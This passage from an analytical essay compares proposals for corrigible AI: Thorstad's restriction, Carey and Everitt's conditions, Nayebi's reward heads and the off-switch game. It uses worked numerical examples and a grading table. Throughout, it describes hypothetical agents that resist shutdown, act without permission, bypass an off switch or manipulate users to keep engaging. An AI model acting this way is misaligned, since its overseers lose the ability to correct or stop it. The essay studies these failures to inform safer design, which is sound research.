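Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will not take an unattended albino snake because they have never seen one before. AI systems also learn general features of situations, so their behaviour in training is evidence about what they will do elsewhere. This is a good objection to the theorem, but while it gives us reason to expect good behaviour in most new situations, it does not guarantee it in the worst ones.

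The restriction also leaves open who decides whether a situation is catastrophic. People may want to shut an agent down because they suspect a danger it has not recognised. If the agent only has to accept requests that would prevent a catastrophe, it will refuse some of those requests when it wrongly thinks its plan is safe.

### Relying on a watchful person

Carey and Everitt make assumptions about the person in charge as well as the agent. They consider a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might manipulate a user into continuing, or open a new window after the user asks to stop. They define a safe arrangement by three conditions:

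- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the person asks it to.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that continuing would be worse.
- Caution: on average, shutting the agent down would not leave the person worse off than a neutral level of zero.

Caution is necessary because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A vigilant person would then have no reason to turn it off, however much they regretted starting it.

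Carey and Everitt prove that, under these conditions, the person does not lose on average. The person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the agent obeys, so the person does at least as well as if the agent always shut down. Caution ensures that always shutting down is no worse than zero.

Suppose continuing is worth 6 in half of all cases and −8 in the other half, while shutdown is always worth 0. A vigilant person stops the agent in the bad cases and gains 3 on average. Now suppose the bad cases are worth −10,000. A person who misses one bad case in a thousand loses 5 on average from these lapses, which brings their average to −2. A missed case could be arbitrarily bad, so Carey and Everitt require vigilance with probability one. They acknowledge that existing methods will sometimes fall short of this.

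Carey and Everitt also describe an algorithm that chooses the most useful behaviour meeting the three conditions. To apply it directly, an agent would need to know what the person really values, because the definitions of vigilance and caution depend on this. But if it knew that, it could pursue those values itself, and instructions would be much less useful. They therefore suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the person and training agents to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

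### Checking only the first few thousand steps

Another option is to limit how far ahead we check for misbehaviour. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. For any computer program, we can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program stops. A general test for misbehaviour would therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. This result matters if hackers might alter an agent in ways its developers did not foresee.

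Nayebi argues that a computer can check an agent's behavior over a limited number of steps in a reasonable time, without revealing the developer's secrets. He suggests that this could cover current safety tests, which run to thousands of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process).

But passing a test of 5,000 steps doesn't show what an agent will do on step 5,001. If the check works by running the agent repeatedly, it may also miss very rare behaviour. Developers could switch off every agent after 5,000 steps so that the check covered its whole run, but that would rely on a working off switch, which is what they were trying to guarantee.

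Black's theorem similarly avoids cycles by excluding the preferences that cause them. The three bears had no reason to stop judging porridge by temperature, so nobody had to keep their preferences single-peaked. The restrictions on agents, however, need someone to enforce them. Thorstad's restriction depends on the agent recognising a catastrophe, Carey and Everitt's on a person who never misses one, and Nayebi's on developers who stop the agent in time.

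Small departures from the assumptions can also do more damage in corrigibility than in majority voting, where a few voters might have preferences that don't fit on a single line. This is because one missed shutdown request could outweigh all the good an agent has done.

### Treating a request as information

A shutdown request gives an agent evidence about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this idea in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which an agent does not know whether an action would be good for a person. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

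Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a person who knows the action's value will allow it at 10 and stop it at −6, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The agent lets the person switch it off because the person knows the action's value and the agent does not.

People also make mistakes, and an agent that is more confident in its own judgement will tolerate fewer of them. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*e*, so the agent will act without permission if *e* is more than 37.5 per cent. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it will act without permission if *e* is above about 0.6 per cent.

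Thorstad uses a similar idea to question what Thornley's First Theorem shows about danger. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the unpleasant things it picks up, but drops them when asked. The First Theorem is about what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier stage at which a person can make a request, and the agent then revises its beliefs.

For example, suppose an agent's work is worth 10 unless it causes a catastrophe worth −1,000, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, continuing is worth 8.99 on average, so it prefers to continue. If an urgent shutdown request raises its estimate to 10 per cent, continuing is worth −91 on average. The agent now prefers shutdown, so by the First Theorem it will try to bring shutdown about. It satisfies all the theorem's conditions, but it has come to prefer shutdown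 at the right time.

Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike disobeying a request, whatever the consequences. This dislike would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley doubts that we can reliably train it, but Thorstad replies that we need to train it separately only if the agent does not already care enough about what people want. He accepts that agents will sometimes fail to do what we want, but thinks this is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

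### When the agent misreads the request

Carey shows what can happen if a programming error affects how an AI system values outcomes. The system can take a safe action worth 1 to a person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows what the risky action is worth and can tell the system what to do. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error in the system's reward function makes it value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50.

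A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it estimates that the result will be worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1. The person then loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average across all cases. In the other cases the person gains at most 2, so using the system leaves them worse off on average.

Giving the person a shutdown button after the risky action has begun does not help if the system decides whether to obey. A faulty system still rates continuing above shutting down. Its model does not include the error as a possibility, so it cannot learn of the error from the person's request.

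The person does better if the programmers hard-code the system to obey. The person can then recommend the safe action and press the button if the system takes the risky one. They gain 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the system works and nothing in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But this protection disappears if the faulty system can bypass the place where the button works.

This is a serious problem because we need a shutdown button mainly when other safeguards have failed. Carey argues that safety should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, rather than on an entire model of human values being correct. Thorstad's example works because the agent knows that catastrophe is bad and takes the shutdown request as a sign that one is likely, but an agent that is wrong about either may not shut down.

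Further difficulties arise even without programming errors. Nayebi describes a result by Andrew Garber and colleagues about a version of the game in which the person and the agent each see only part of the situation. In that version, giving the person more information can make the agent less willing to wait, because waiting also conveys information.

Thorstad cites Sven Neth's 2025 paper *Off-switching not guaranteed* as an opposing view. Neth argues that an agent might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. The usual proof that free information cannot hurt assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and expects to use the information well. An agent that treats risk differently might prefer not to learn, while another might value information but expect the person's answer to be misleading.

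Using grades to avoid Arrow's theorem has a similar problem. An employer who knows that Ms Measly is strict can reasonably discount a D from her. Likewise, an agent that thinks its overseer is easily frightened will discount an urgent request. If the agent is wrong about the overseer, repeating the request may not help, because the agent will discount it again.

Arrow's difficulty went away when people's utilities could be compared on a common scale. Similarly, requests can remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown if it understands them correctly. But an agent that misunderstands them may have a reason to stop others from correcting the mistake, while an official who misjudges how badly off people are usually has no such reason.

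### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi divides the agent's reward into five parts, which he calls heads, and gives the safety heads much larger weights than the task. The weights below are one example that meets his conditions when the task reward is always between −10 and 10 and the smallest penalty for unnecessary impact is 0.5:

| Head | Score | Example weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | 1 for waiting for permission, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 100 |
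| Switch access | 0 if the agent does not change the chance that the off switch works, otherwise as low as −1 | 80 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if all the agent's messages are true, −1 if any is false | 60 |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent does not change how achievable various other goals are, otherwise as low as −1 | 50 |
| Task | Between −10 and 10 | 1 |

An agent that waits for permission scores at least 100 − 60 − 50 − 10 = −20, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. An agent that acts without permission scores at most −100 + 60 + 10 = −30. The agent should therefore always wait. Similar calculations show that it should tell the truth and avoid unnecessary impact.

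Nayebi proves that for a single decision, the best policy under such weights defers to people, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, has the least possible impact, and then does its task as well as these requirements allow. Because the agent always waits, the task head only affects which truthful, low-impact message it sends to the person. The agent cannot act on its own, even when that would be useful.

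This agent cares about how it treats the button, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley worries that an aversion to manipulating the button might be too weak. Nayebi's weights address this worry, because the task reward has a limit and no opportunity can outweigh the safety heads. But the weights do not ensure that the aversion is general enough. If the agent learns to count some kinds of interference as waiting, its deference head will reward them.

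### What depends on learning the heads

The safety heads could be slightly wrong, and the agent might not find the best plan. Nayebi therefore gives an upper limit on the probability that it acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or has unnecessary impact:

Probability of failure ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × reward error).

The three Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. In the example, they are 10, 50 and 5, so the first bracket is 0.32. If both errors are 0.1, the probability of failure is at most 16 per cent. If both are 1, the limit is 160 per cent, which guarantees nothing, even though an error of 1 is small compared with a weight of 100.

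The reward error is also the largest error across all possible cases, not the average. A truthfulness head that is almost always right may still be badly wrong about an unusual kind of lie, and a capable agent might find that case. Making all the weights ten times larger does not help, because it makes the heads' mistakes ten times larger too.

The guarantee is harder to extend to a series of decisions, because breaking a rule now might bring enough reward later to make up for it. In Nayebi's proof, adjusting the weights is enough only if a reward at the next step counts for less than a third as much as one now. Otherwise, designers must limit the rewards more tightly. A useful agent usually has to be much more patient than this, as Thornley's Third Theorem assumes.

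The agent also adds all five heads into one number. If it could tamper with that total, it might have the same reason to do so as the agents in Nayebi's impossibility result. Nayebi assumes that developers will fix the heads in advance and that any new agents will inherit them. The version published in 2026 adds a penalty for changing them. Nayebi describes the framework as a guide to what developers should measure rather than a ready-made solution for current language models. He leaves learning the heads to future work.

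Even a perfectly corrigible agent need not be beneficial. Suppose every action is worth −2 to the person and shutdown is worth −1, but the person approves everything. The agent can wait, tell the truth and follow every instruction while making the person worse off than shutdown would. To show that people benefit, Nayebi assumes the same vigilance and caution as Carey and Everitt do.

### Strict priority and small differences

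Ranking safety first makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense, just as urgency is when an emergency department ranks patients by urgency first. Both rankings have the drawback that a tiny difference in the first criterion can outweigh any difference in the others, so a slightly safer action can beat a much more useful one.

The deference head avoids this problem because it has only a few possible scores. Once an agent waits, its choices tie on deference, so the other heads can break the tie. The low-impact head could cause more trouble, since a slight side effect might rule out a very useful plan. Nayebi suggests rounding the impact penalty or ignoring impacts below a threshold. Someone then has to decide which side effects are too small to count, and many small ones might add up to serious harm.

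Nayebi's agent has no reason to waste resources repeatedly checking its button, because the switch-access head compares the switch's condition with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. But this head penalises any change in the switch's chance of working, including an improvement, so it would discourage the agent from repairing a broken switch. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to make such repairs.

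### How the proposals do on the five tests

| Proposal | Separate reason | Removes difficulty | Holds in use | Price stated | Unplanned results | Main reason for the grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility indifference | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | The agent does not fight over the button, but may let it stop working |
| Fewer situations | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | The guarantees need someone to keep the agent within their limits |
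| Requests as information | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | An agent should learn from people, but a faulty one may misread them |
| Safety above the task | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | The ranking makes sense, but developers have to learn very accurate heads |

Treating requests as information is the most principled of these proposals. People had reasons to want AI systems to learn from them before anyone studied the off-switch game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already developed this approach for learning human preferences in general. They then found that it could make an agent accept shutdown without being specially programmed to.

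Utility indifference comes closest to being ad hoc. There is good reason to want an agent that does not influence people's decision to shut it down, and Armstrong proposed the method long before Thornley proved his theorems. But the only reason to give the correcting term its exact value is to cancel an incentive. The method may have other uses, since Carey and Everitt suggest that indifference could also remove an agent's incentive to lie.

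Considering fewer situations is principled when we have evidence that the excluded ones will not occur or do not matter. Thorstad gives reasons to focus on catastrophes, but an agent could not use them to recognise one. Carey and Everitt's conditions work better as a definition of success than as a description of how people will behave. Nayebi has already used these conditions in a different model, which is a modest benefit that was not planned.

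Developers could combine these proposals, but doing so helps most when the safeguards fail for different reasons. A sign error in an agent's model of human values might make it misread a request without affecting a separate, hard-coded rule to obey. By contrast, combining Nayebi's reward heads with Carey and Everitt's conditions gives no extra protection against a distracted overseer, because both guarantee that people benefit only if the overseer is vigilant.
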